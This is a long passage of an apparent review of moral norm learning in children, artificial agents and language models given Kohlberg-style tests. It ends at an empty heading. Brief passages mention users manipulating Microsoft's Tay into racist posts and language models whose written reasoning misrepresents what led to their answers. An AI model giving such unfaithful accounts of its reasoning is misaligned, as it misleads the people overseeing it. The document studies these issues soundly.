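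Consensus is good evidence only if people have reached their opinions independently. If a thousand villagers learned a rule from the same priest, their agreement is closer to one person's opinion than to a thousand independent ones, and a child who has met nobody else cannot tell whether their opinions are independent. This would explain why the children Nisan questioned in traditional villages thought it was wrong everywhere to call a teacher by his first name.

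Agreement about a rule is less helpful in explaining Turiel's original findings. A four-year-old in California has probably never met anyone who defends wearing pyjamas to school, yet in most studies such children treat the rule against it as local. Agreement can therefore hardly be their only evidence of a rule's scope.

### Where the candidate rules and the examples come from

In all these models, the psychologist decides which rules the learner chooses between. The girl with the toys has more possibilities to consider. Perhaps the rule applies only to girls, or only on days when Grandmother visits, or only to those three toys. The last is the narrowest, so the size principle would lead her to choose it unless she started with some preference for broader rules, and she would learn nothing about any other toy. A few children on the island reasoned this way and said that only certain Glerks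 could not wear hats.

A learner therefore needs a short list of sensible candidate rules, and she must understand the difference between causing something and allowing it before she can consider an act-based rule. The size principle helps her choose among the candidates but does not explain where they come from. Children may contribute more candidates of their own than adults do. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, report that young children enforce norms they have made up themselves. In *Active inductive inference in children and adults* (2023), 54 children of about nine and 50 adults tried to discover hidden rules by running their own tests, and the children's guesses were substantially more complex. Those rules concerned causes rather than conduct, but if children also consider more complicated norms than adults do, experiments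 in which adults choose between two simple alternatives may be a poor guide to how children infer norms.

The assumption about sampling is doubtful as well. May reports that Nichols relies partly on recorded conversations, which suggest that children mostly hear about what they should or shouldn't do themselves. But parents mainly react to what a child is doing in front of them, as the mothers in Dahl's recordings did, and a child who bites someone is usually easier to notice than one who fails to stop a friend from biting. The shortage of examples about allowing harm may therefore reflect what parents notice rather than what the rule covers.

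Children could also reach the narrow reading from the absence of complaints. If a girl walks past her brother's truck every day and nobody complains, that is evidence that the rule does not require her to move it. This is compatible with the aim of Partington and colleagues, who set out to explain how people learn where a rule stops without being told.

Parents complain about some omissions, such as not saying thank you or not tidying up. May adds that adults also wrong one another in many ways by omission, such as by leaving debts unpaid or forgetting birthdays. Nichols can accept this, because a learner who hears such complaints should infer a wider rule. Researchers could test this by counting how often children hear complaints, under each rule, about what they failed to do or prevent, and then checking whether children treat the rules that draw more of these complaints as outcome-based.

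### Innate grammar and aversion

Nativists such as John Mikhail compare moral development to learning a language. Children make fine distinctions that nobody has taught them, such as between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it, and nativists conclude that something like a moral grammar must be innate. Nichols replies that children have richer evidence than nativists think. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen ones, so if the violations children see are all intended harms, the size principle favours the narrower rule. This shows that children could learn the distinction from examples, but not that they do. Comparing families would be a better test. If children learn to expect act-based rules, that expectation should be weaker in children whose parents often hold them responsible for what they let happen.

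On another view, a child can learn an act-based rule without inferring its scope. *Act versus Impact* (2022) describes theories in which people evaluate actions through two processes, one that attaches value to kinds of action themselves and another that considers their expected results. A toddler who faced tears and anger whenever she bit someone may come to dislike biting. She has no such feeling about standing by while a friend bites, so her aversion is already act-based.

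This is a simple explanation for biting, but it does not work for ribbons on an imaginary island, because nobody has had bad experiences with them. People also distinguish between acts when little emotion is involved. Most think it permissible to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a stranger in front of it to save five. Nichols and Mallon, in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, found a similar difference with versions of these dilemmas designed to provoke little emotion, which suggests that people were applying a rule.

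May thinks children need both kinds of learning. Parents tell them not to lie but rarely list the exceptions, and children may discover that white lies are acceptable because nobody punishes such lies and being told one doesn't hurt much. He also doubts that statistical learning explains every change in a rule's scope. Americans of many ages and religious denominations became more accepting of gay people within a few decades, and he attributes much of this to people learning that someone they already loved was gay. They could not easily respect a daughter's relationship and keep condemning others like it. Resolving this conflict between their own judgments is much closer to how Kohlberg thought people move from one stage to the next than to statistical learning.

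## How artificial agents represent and learn norms

Unlike parents, programmers who want a robot to follow norms must decide how it will store them, and their choice limits what the robot can do later. If the robot stores only which action earned the most praise in each situation, it cannot explain which norm it is following or notice that two norms conflict. Malle and colleagues therefore followed their definition of a norm with a list of what a robot would need.

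### Norms as numbers

Writing a norm as an if-then statement, such as "if you are in a library, be quiet", causes a problem in standard logic, which counts an if-then statement as true whenever its first half is false. For somebody on a beach, "if you are in a library, you must shout" would be true as well. Malle and colleagues suggest instead attaching a value to an action in a context. The value is 0 if the action is prohibited, 0.5 if it is optional and 1 if it is prescribed, and values in between represent how strongly people demand it. English speakers largely agree that "forbidden" is stronger than "frowned upon" and "required" is stronger than "suggested", so a robot could treat such words as points on the scale.

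The definition of a norm also includes its prevalence, or how many people follow it. Malle and colleagues describe a proposal to express prevalence as an interval of uncertainty around the value for demand. This mixes up prevalence and demand, which their definition keeps separate. If everyone in an office demands that people wash their own cups but only half of them do, the demand is still certain. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) represent a norm with five parts: a community, a context, an action, a value for demand and a separate value for prevalence. They also mention a scale from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription, on which a norm's strength is its distance from zero.

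Intervals are still useful for recording what the robot does not know. Suppose it asks ten people in a library whether phone calls are forbidden, and six say yes, one says no and three don't know. In Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of incomplete evidence, the robot would store the interval from 0.6 to 0.9. The lower end is the share of answers that support the norm, and the upper end is the share that do not contradict it. A single figure of 0.75 would not show whether people disagreed or didn't know. In 2017, Vasanth Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle combined such intervals with a learning algorithm, so that an agent could learn the norms of different contexts from people who were unsure of them.

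The robot also has to use its norms when it plans. A prescription gives it a goal, a permission leaves its current goals unchanged, and a prohibition stops it from pursuing a goal in a certain way. Checking every possible action against every prohibition could soon overwhelm the robot, so Malle and colleagues suggest that it mainly follow the prescriptions for the context it is in.

Malle, Rosen and colleagues tested how far norms depend on context. They showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library and a beach, and gave them a minute to type what people are supposed to do there or are not allowed to do. Of the 80 most common prescriptions, 70 appeared for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions. A robot that moves from the library to the beach would therefore need new prescriptions but could keep many of its prohibitions. The lists probably understate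 how many prohibitions places share, because hardly anyone thinks to list a rule as general as not hitting people. A robot that relied mainly on local prescriptions might overlook such rules.

Malle and colleagues also think that norms form a network, in which two norms are strongly linked if the same contexts tend to bring both to mind. If the robot identifies the norms of being quiet and returning its books, it could then retrieve the other library norms. The network is mostly a hypothesis. People did name the most widely shared norms first, as they would if each context had a core of important norms, but little is known about how the other norms are linked.

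### A conflict worked out in numbers

When every available action breaks some norm, the robot has to compare how serious the violations are. In a 2018 algorithm that Malle and colleagues describe, a violation is more serious the stronger the norm is and the longer the violation lasts. A simplified version with invented numbers multiplies the norm's strength, measured as its distance from 0.5, by the violation's duration.

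Suppose a care robot is passing through a nursing home at night when a resident calls for a glass of water. Talking in the corridor at night has a value of 0.2, so the norm against it has a strength of 0.3. Answering a resident has a value of 0.95, so that norm has a strength of 0.45. If the robot answers, it will have to talk for two minutes, which carries a penalty of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If a nurse will arrive in one minute, the penalty for staying silent is only 0.45 × 1 = 0.45, so the robot should wait. If she will take five minutes, the penalty for silence is 0.45 × 5 = 2.25, so the robot should answer.

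Uncertainty can change the decision. If the robot can only estimate that the value of talking is between 0.1 and 0.3, the loss from answering is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the robot can't tell whether that is more than 0.45. It would then have a good reason to ask a member of staff what people there expect.

The example also shows a danger in adding up penalties over time. Because the scale has a maximum, a mild violation can outweigh a terrible one if it lasts long enough. Talking with a value of 0.4 carries a penalty of 0.1 per minute, or 6 for an hour, whereas a minute of something absolutely forbidden carries a penalty of only 0.5. A robot that minimized the total would hit someone to avoid an hour of mildly annoying conversation. Designers could make the penalties rise much more steeply near the ends of the scale or stop the robot from trading off certain norms, but they would have to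 decide which norms to treat this way.

### Recognising the context

A robot must know what context it is in to apply the right norms. In 2019, Malle and colleagues wrote that sophisticated scene understanding was not possible for artificial agents. Programs could identify objects, but not the relations that define a context, such as a person in a certain role doing a certain thing in a certain place. Malle and Scheutz were more hopeful in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015). They thought AI could already master norms if designers restricted it to a manageable setting such as elderly home care. The two views are compatible, since Malle and colleagues also recommended limiting the number of contexts in 2019.

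The 2019 claim is out of date for photographs. Language models that accept images came into wide use in 2023, and they can usually identify a relation between people in roles, such as a waitress taking a customer's order. The claim may still partly hold for robots that must follow events as they happen. Malle and colleagues pointed out that relations unfold over different lengths of time. For example, a raised voice may belong to a quarrel or to a joke that somebody began ten minutes earlier.

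An agent that can recognise a library may still be unable to identify which norms apply there. An experiment by Malle, Rosen and colleagues would make a good test of this. They showed 100 people pictures of places and asked whether various norms applied. Other people had listed half of the norms for the place shown and the other half for different places. The participants accepted more than 90 per cent of the local prescriptions but only about half of those from other places. The difference was much smaller for prohibitions. If an image-reading model accepted prescriptions from other places as readily as local ones, it would have recognised the scene without identifying what people expect of one another there.

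### Four kinds of evidence for a machine

People learn norms from instruction, from how others behave, from the consequences of that behaviour, and from approval and disapproval. Malle and colleagues think artificial agents should use all four.

Instruction seems the simplest way to teach a robot norms, and by 2019 robots had learned recipes from written text and new actions from spoken commands. But robots, like children, are seldom told everything a rule covers. A robot told to knock before entering must work out whether to do so at a shop, at an open door or during a fire. Language models reduce this difficulty because they have learned from descriptions of many ordinary situations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, suggest using such a model to judge whether an action complies with a norm written in plain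 language, or to translate legal documents into formal rules. But text can be out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses a method that uses children's stories as examples of normal behaviour, and warns that even stories written ten years ago may reflect parenting norms that people have since abandoned.

Researchers have used *inverse reinforcement learning* to build agents that learn from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards and learns how to behave, whereas in the inverse kind it observes behaviour and works out what rewards would make that behaviour sensible. On the beach, the agent would conclude that people value both queuing and eating ice cream, but would miss that they demand only queuing of one another. It also has trouble with norms that apply only to some people, so after watching a class it might infer that the teacher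 was breaking the pupils' rules.

Observation also reveals few prohibitions, because when people obey one there is usually nothing to see. But an observer who knows what people want can learn something from what they don't do. If hungry people keep walking past a tree full of apples, there may be a rule against picking them. This is evidence from consequences, since each of them gives up something attractive. Malle and colleagues wrote that no algorithm at the time could use such evidence. To do so, a robot would have to infer a person's goals, work out what she could have done instead, and compare the benefits and drawbacks for her and everyone else.

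A robot could learn norms from approval and disapproval by ordinary reinforcement learning, with praise as reward and scolding as punishment. But it should not have to learn by trial and error not to push past people on crutches. Designers could let it practise in a virtual world, though building a realistic one may be as hard as programming the norms. It could also watch people scold one another, but it would see few violations in a well-behaved community, which is where its designers would most like to train it. People rarely praise ordinary good behaviour, so it would also learn few prescriptions.

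### Rules that an agent can state

Malle and colleagues' main objection to reward-based methods is that they produce suitable behaviour without representing norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, tried instead to infer explicit rules from behaviour. They used linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. It can express rules about the order of events, such as "keep vacuuming until the room is clean".

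Their program tries many formulas and scores each one by its length and by how well it explains the behaviour. The second part of the score depends on the *violation cost*, roughly the smallest number of moments that one would have to delete from a record to make the formula true of the rest. If a room was clean at seven of ten moments, the formula "the room is always clean" has a violation cost of three. In the full version, a deletion at time *t* counts as γ^t, with γ below 1, so later violations matter less. The program then subtracts the violation cost for an agent that acts at random, because otherwise it would favour empty formulas that any behaviour satisfies.

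In the first test, an agent could try to bring about a good state or not try, and trying succeeded only 1 per cent of the time. The agent always tried, and its goal was for the good state to hold at every moment. When the program considered only what had happened, it found the correct formula in 2 of 20 runs and chose a formula that nothing could satisfy in the other 18. When it also considered what the agent had been trying to do, it found the correct formula in all 20.

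The second test used a simulated vacuum cleaner that had to recharge its battery. The researchers gave it the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean", but their program never recovered this rule. In every run, it found "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean". Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that these describe the behaviour better because they are simpler and lead to the same actions. That is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner, but a norm about how to do something can differ from a goal even if both have so far led to the same behaviour.

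The method was also slow. The vacuum cleaner had only 77 possible states and five actions, but the program took about nine hours on average when it considered the cleaner's actions. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. Kasenberg and Scheutz also concede that inverse reinforcement learning could probably have handled both tests faster. However, people can read and correct a formula, and a robot with two formulas can detect when they conflict. Using formulas does not solve the problem of the ice cream queue, because "always eventually eat ice cream" can also be written as a formula.

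*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) extends this kind of learning to formulas about probabilities, and cites work that runs the search on graphics processors. Kasenberg and Scheutz had also suggested that a learner could invent new situations and ask for a demonstration. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the learner likewise asks questions to distinguish between the remaining formulas. An agent learning norms could do this instead of waiting a long time for somebody to break a rule, but it would still have to ask whether people demand the behaviour, not just whether they do it.

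### Learning from a group's punishments

The methods described so far assume that the norms already exist. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) studied whether agents could create norms by punishing one another. In one of its games, the agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so the group did best if everyone planted the same one. But half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half preferred green. Each agent also did better by eating while others planted.

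An agent could zap another with a beam that froze it for 25 time steps, and a second zap soon afterwards also cost the victim ten points. Every agent had access to a record of all the zaps in the game. Without being told which behaviour was wrong, each agent used this record to train a neural network to predict whether the group would punish what another agent was doing. The agent received a bonus for zapping when its network predicted disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it did not.

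Over 20 runs, these agents converged on a single colour more than agents without the network did, and on average the leading colour covered over half the field. They also earned more, even counting what they lost when punished. They punished about as often as the other agents, so the improvement must have come from whom they punished and when. They also did better in a second game, where they had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. But some groups in the first game settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred, because a few chance events early on were enough to establish a norm.

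The researchers had to stop the networks from learning partway through training. When learning continued, the group's earnings rose quickly and then collapsed. One possible explanation is that once the agents had eliminated a behaviour, the networks received no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as wrong. This would be the difficulty that Malle and colleagues expected in well-behaved communities. Another is that the agents kept punishing cooperative behaviour by accident, and the networks learned from these mistakes. The researchers could not determine which explanation was right.

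Agents that learned only from the zaps they had seen did better than agents without a network, but worse than those with the full record. Children are more like the agents that learned only from what they had seen, though children also hear gossip. The experiment shows how a shared standard can arise from punishment, provided that agents already want to punish what their group punishes. The researchers built in that desire, so the experiment cannot explain where it comes from in three-year-olds.

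### How a pointless rule can help

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) asked why societies have so many rules that seem to serve no purpose, such as taboos on harmless foods. They placed eight agents in a simulated world with berries of many colours. Each berry was worth four points, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred time steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent began to get only one point per berry. By then it had eaten many others, so it was hard to learn which colour was poisonous.

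Some groups had no rules. In others, an agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared in a different colour to the other agents, who could then punish it. In a third set of groups, eating one particular harmless berry had the same effect. A punished agent always lost 35 points. The punisher gained 15 points if the victim was marked by the colour change and lost 20 if not.

Agents did better with a taboo on the poisonous berry, although each correct punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points. Adding a pointless taboo improved their results further. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, found this benefit in the middle stages of learning, so it may be more of a head start than a permanent advantage.

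Köster and colleagues explain that punishing offenders is a general skill, because an agent must spot a marked neighbour, get close and aim, whatever the neighbour has eaten. A second taboo produces more offenders, so agents get more practice at punishing. Once most agents can punish reliably, they all quickly learn which berries lead to punishment. But they have to learn to comply separately for each berry.

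Every agent in these groups starts as a beginner, whereas children grow up among adults who already know how to enforce rules, so the extra practice might matter much less in a human society. Researchers could test this by adding a few experienced punishers to the simulation and seeing whether the pointless taboo still helped. The agents also did not have to learn what the rules were, because the program marked the offenders and rewarded the others for punishing them, but three-year-olds correct a puppet without such markers or rewards.

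### Inferring norms without punishment

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan designed a learner that tries to infer norms from what other agents do, without using punishment. It assumes that these agents seek rewards but also follow some shared set of norms. It starts with a list of possible norms and a low probability for each. Whenever another agent acts, the learner calculates how likely the action would be if a given norm existed and updates that norm's probability by Bayes' rule.

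To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose the learner starts by giving a 5 per cent probability to a ban on taking apples from other agents' land. It sees a hungry agent walk round a neighbour's orchard. If the agent would do this 90 per cent of the time under a ban and 30 per cent of the time without one, the odds of a ban triple. After six such detours, the probability is about 97 per cent. If an agent then walks in and takes an apple, the odds fall by a factor of seven and the probability drops to about 85 per cent. The learner has inferred the ban by watching agents forgo a benefit to obey it, a kind of evidence that Malle and colleagues said in 2019 no algorithm could use.

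In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed five norms in a world of apple trees and a river that became polluted. One norm required cleaners to clean the river within 20 time steps if it was more than 30 per cent polluted. The learner chose from 68 possible norms and learned most of the five within 300 time steps, whereas methods based on trial and error need millions. This comparison favours the Bayesian learner, because it started with a list of possible norms and a fairly accurate model of how its world worked. The researchers had chosen that list in advance, as in the studies of people inferring a rule's scope.

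The learner also inferred far too many norms. By the end, it believed in 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it believed in were real, or about four real norms and nine false ones. Some false norms were variations on real ones, such as rules that set a slightly different limit for pollution. Others came from coincidence. Because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, the learner never saw anyone move when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted, and concluded that moving was forbidden above that level. Three-year-olds make a similar mistake when they take a stranger's game with a snail shell for a rule, but the learner's mistakes became relatively more common as it saw more. A quarter of the way through, 47 per cent of the norms it believed in were real.

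It made the opposite mistake about a norm that required farmers to pay cleaners in apples. The farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed. The learner counted these failures as evidence against the norm, and even at the end gave it a probability of only about 40 per cent. To avoid this, it would have to recognise when an agent is trying to comply, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's program did by taking account of the agent's goals.

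In another experiment, old agents "died" and were replaced by new ones that knew none of the norms. The agents passed on a ban on eating too many apples even when they lived for only 50 time steps, but they often lost the obligations even when they lived for 600. Malle and colleagues had expected prohibitions to be harder than obligations to learn by watching. Obligations were harder to pass on here partly because every agent followed the ban, whereas only two at a time were cleaners. The agents also reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps, and sometimes gave up on an obligation halfway through.

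Three learners that started without any norms gradually came to believe in the same ones, many of them useless. Each learner tried out possible norms, and the others took its behaviour as evidence for them. This required no punishment, but the researchers had made the agents want to comply with whatever norms they believed in. That motivation is easier to build into a machine than to instil in a child, so the experiment is better evidence of how agents can discover norms than of why anyone follows them.

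### Giving an agent norms to start with

Malle and colleagues concluded that observation alone would not produce an agent that could be trusted with norms. They recommended a hybrid approach, in which designers give the agent an initial set of legal, moral and social norms and it learns new ones and adjusts the old. Malle, Rosen and colleagues turned this into a procedure. Researchers first ask members of a community which norms apply in the places where the robot will work. For a nursing robot, they would also consult hospital manuals and training materials. The program then plays a game in which it proposes actions for various situations and people tell it what they think of each one. The robot begins work only after further practice in virtual reality.

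This avoids the worst trial and error, and the robot can keep learning from the people around it, though some of them will teach it badly. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay got it to post racist messages within a day of its release. Malle and colleagues mention Tay but trust communities to make up for a few bad teachers, as they do with children. That may be too optimistic for a robot in a hospital, where one bad lesson could lead it to injure a patient. Designers could protect some of the starting norms from later learning, but the robot would then keep any mistaken ones too.

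Agents built on language models, common in 2026, already use a version of this hybrid. They learn many norms from text, and developers then train them further with written principles and people's judgments of their answers. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a language model could supply a Bayesian learner with its initial probabilities for different norms. This would help supply the possible rules, since nobody would have to write out a list of 68. But text comes from many communities and periods, whereas Malle, Rosen and colleagues start with the people the robot will work among. A model may learn from text how people generally behave in nursing homes without learning that the residents of a particular ward like the night staff to stop and talk.

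## What moral-stage tests show when given to language models

Language models answer questions in words, so researchers can give them the tests that Kohlberg and Rest designed for people, and several groups have done so since 2023. Most of the models do well, and the later ones usually give the kinds of reasons that Kohlberg placed at Stages 5 and 6. Their scores are harder to interpret than a person's, which can be compared with decades of research on how people of different ages and levels of education answer.

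### From questionnaire to prompt

The DIT is fairly easy to adapt because respondents only rate and rank prewritten considerations. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gave models each dilemma and its considerations in a prompt and asked what the person in the story should do. Models sometimes favour an answer because of its place in a list, so the researchers put the considerations in eight orders and the possible decisions in six, making 48 versions of each dilemma. They used five of Rest's six dilemmas and wrote four new ones that could not have been in any model's training data. In one, a teacher in northern India can rent a home in a vegetarian neighbourhood only if he hides that he eats meat.

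GPT-4 had a P score of 55.7, within the usual range for graduate students (53 to 63). GPT-3, an older model, scored 29.8. Ranking the statements at random would give 30.6 on average, and pupils near the end of high school also score about 30. But GPT-3 often just picked the first, third, fifth and seventh statements in the list, rather than reasoning as a teenager would. A program can therefore get a score that would describe a person's moral outlook while ignoring the content of the statements.

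The new dilemmas were not always harder than the old ones. Most models did well on a new dilemma about a man who must choose between attending a friend's wedding and fixing an urgent software fault, and all of them did badly on two of Rest's dilemmas. GPT-4 did poorly on the dilemma about the vegetarian neighbourhood. Memory of the published test therefore cannot explain all the results.

Some of these comparisons rest on little evidence. In a slightly earlier trial, *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) gave ChatGPT a simplified DIT with 24 questions. ChatGPT scored 45.8, one question below the undergraduate median of 50.

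Kohlberg's interview is harder to adapt because his interviewers asked follow-up questions. In the adapted versions, the language model usually writes a single answer, and people or other language models assign that answer to a stage.

### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six dilemmas: Heinz and the drug, the runaway trolley, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. They posed each dilemma in three ways: plainly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Each model answered three times in each condition. GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 then assigned the answers to Kohlberg's stages.

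| Stage | Models' answers | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The models gave postconventional reasons 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent in the human reference. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but size accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, had an average stage of 5.17. Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode had the highest average, 6.00.

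Models scored an average of 5.20 when asked plain questions, 5.48 when told to reason step by step and 5.61 when given the role of a philosopher. Kasat and colleagues conclude that the prompt makes no significant difference. But a test with 13 models could easily miss a real effect, and the 0.41 gap between plain questions and the philosopher's role is larger than the 0.33 gap between the highest-scoring dilemma (the trolley) and the lowest (the stolen food).

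Kasat and colleagues call their explanation *moral ventriloquism*. The people and models that rate answers during training tend to reward answers that mention rights, dignity and the prevention of harm. Kasat and colleagues think this teaches models to talk like people at the highest stages without the development that leads people there. They present this as a hypothesis, since answers alone cannot show what produced them.

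All 13 models came out before October 2025, and none is among the strongest of late 2026. Newer models may well score as high, given how little model size affected scores, but the study cannot show whether their choices match their reasons any better.

### Have the models learned only the language?

The human reference is too rough for a precise comparison. Its percentages are round numbers, which Kasat and colleagues attribute partly to the Moral Machine experiment of 2018. That experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and did not sort their reasons into stages. The reference also includes Stage 6, which Kohlberg dropped from his manual. The judges put 31 per cent of the models' answers in that stage, so they cannot have been following his later scoring rules. Lenient scoring could make models look advanced, as Kohlberg's earlier manual did with teenagers.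 Researchers could check this by having the judges score people's written answers to the same six dilemmas.

The three judges agreed closely, with average stages between 5.35 and 5.47. But all three are language models with similar training, and may share a bias toward high-minded language. Kasat and colleagues recommend checking their results against human scorers.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, used human scorers. They had 14 models play the role of a teacher and respond to 88 new dilemmas about school life. Nine experts assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's three levels, scored 1 to 3. When the models answered in Chinese, their average scores ranged from 2.48 to 2.93, so about half or more of each model's answers were postconventional. Lenient model judges and famous dilemmas therefore do not fully explain the high scores.

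Kasat and colleagues also report inconsistent statistics. They measure how far each model's answers differ from the human reference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which normally runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The caption of their first figure gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.76, but the results section reports values above 0.60 for every model, with a mean of 0.71. The pooled percentages in the table above give only about 0.36. Another chart shows Stage 4 answers from just two models and almost nothing lower, which would put about 98 per cent of answers at Stages 5 and 6, not 86 per cent. Most answers are postconventional on any of these figures, but the exact size of the difference from people is unreliable.

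Models may still do better on dilemmas like Heinz's and the runaway trolley because those dilemmas are famous. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) also used them. Such stories contain little except the two things in conflict, so models don't have to sort the morally relevant facts from the rest. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes an experiment with new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Several models did significantly worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became much worse at picking out what mattered. This result is better evidence about the models' moral reasoning than a high stage score is, because it identifies a weakness, something that people did and the models failed to do.

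The claim that the models did not develop is also hard to test by comparing models of different sizes. Kasat and colleagues expected larger models to reason at higher stages if they were developing, as older children do, but a large model does not start out as a small one. Researchers would have to test one model repeatedly during its training, as Kohlberg returned to the same boys. If it skipped the lower stages, that would show only that it had learned differently from a child.

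Kasat and colleagues also see it as a flaw that the models reason at nearly the same stage in every dilemma. Kohlberg would have concluded nearly the opposite, because his theory requires this consistency. People's answers vary more than the theory allows, so the models fit his description of a stage better than people do. The models' choices still depended on the details of the dilemma. They nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas, and nearly always followed it in the doctor dilemma.

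The evidence that training on ratings caused the high scores is weak. Kasat and colleagues say that Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained mainly for programming, had less moral training and scored lower. It used a sparser moral vocabulary, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than GPT-4o's (5.22) or the general-purpose Qwen3-32B's (5.00). A better test would compare the same model before and after it was trained on ratings.

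A high score need not indicate failure. Experienced judges and moral philosophers would presumably also give more postconventional answers than most people, and nobody would conclude that they were only repeating phrases. Developers may want a model to consider people's rights before it appeals to the law. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current models are closer to some aspects of moral competence than many people believe. It defines moral competence as recognising, understanding and acting on reasons. A stage test mainly provides evidence about the first two.

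Good answers do not prove understanding. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions, including their mistakes. Such a system would not be good at mathematics, and a model could similarly learn which reasons people admire without being able to work out which reasons apply to a new case.

### When reasons and choices come apart

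The most serious criticism in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* is that some models make choices that don't match the reasons they give. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B showed the largest gaps, giving Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers associated with Stages 3 or 4. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, both trained to reason at length, showed the smallest gaps. Across all 13 models, however, reasons and choices were fairly strongly related.

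However, Kohlberg assigned stages to reasons, not choices. One of the study's charts labels breaking the rule as the principled choice. By that standard, a model that tells Heinz to respect the druggist's rights and campaign for a better law looks inconsistent, although its reason supports its choice. So does a model that tells a doctor to be honest because patients have a right to know. A model would contradict itself if it argued that life matters more than property and then told Heinz to let his wife die. The published scores do not separate such contradictions from cases in which the reason supports the choice.

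*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* compares judgment and action more directly, using offensive but harmless acts like those in Haidt's studies. GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but often helped when someone asked it to make them possible. It always refused in a control case where the person openly intended harm. This gap between judgment and action is not necessarily a fault. A librarian may disapprove of a book and still fetch it because she thinks people should decide for themselves what to read. To tell tolerance from inconsistency, researchers would have to ask the model both whether the act is wrong and whether helping with it is wrong.

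A model's choices can also conflict with one another. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), researchers showed five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. If a model rates cruelty as worse than betrayal, and betrayal as worse than cheating, it should rate cruelty as worse than cheating. The models' choices often didn't fit a consistent ranking, even when the researchers allowed for some random error. A model could therefore give an excellent reason for each choice and still not rank the values consistently. Real dilemmas may not call for a single ranking, though, since one betrayal can be much worse than another.

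The reasons a model gives also depend on whose decision it is considering. *Mind the Gap* reports that models treat social bonds as a strong influence when predicting what people would do, but give them less weight in their own choices. Models can therefore describe the loyalties that Kohlberg placed at Stage 3, even if they rarely offer them as their own reasons. A stage score measures only the reasons a model gives in answer to a particular question, not the full range it can use.

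Kasat and colleagues cite other studies in which models' written reasoning misrepresented what had led to their answers, which is a reason for caution about any test that scores explanations. Kohlberg's interviews have the same weakness if Haidt is right about people's reasons. But with a model, unlike a person, researchers can examine its internal workings, or change one detail of a prompt and ask again without the first answer influencing the second.

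### Language and role

The language of a question can affect a model's score more than the model's size does. In Jiang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 scored 2.00 in English and 2.93 in Chinese, and four other Chinese-made models rose by similar amounts. The other nine models changed little. Jiang and colleagues attribute the increases to the cultural and ethical norms in the models' training data. This may be right, but it does not explain why other Chinese-made models scored about the same in both languages. Five models also scored almost exactly 2.00 in English, which is suspicious and could reflect how they wrote their answers or how the experts rated them.

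*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) also found that models rated the acceptability of various acts differently in different languages. When the stories left the institutional background unclear, prompts in Danish and Japanese produced harsher ratings of predatory officials than prompts in Hindi and Bengali. The study links this difference to perceived corruption in the countries where these languages are spoken. Ratings of favouritism towards relatives hardly varied. Psychologists would hesitate to assign a person to a stage from one interview if her judgments changed this much when she switched languages.

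The effect of role is less clear. Jiang and colleagues had every model play a teacher, so their study cannot show how the models would have answered without the role. The study does compare Qwen3-235B with and without its reasoning mode. In English, the model scored 2.81 with reasoning and 2.68 without it. But the scores without reasoning are identical in English and Chinese for all five types of dilemma, which looks like a copying error. If the English scores are the wrong ones, the comparison is invalid.

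### Turiel's questions

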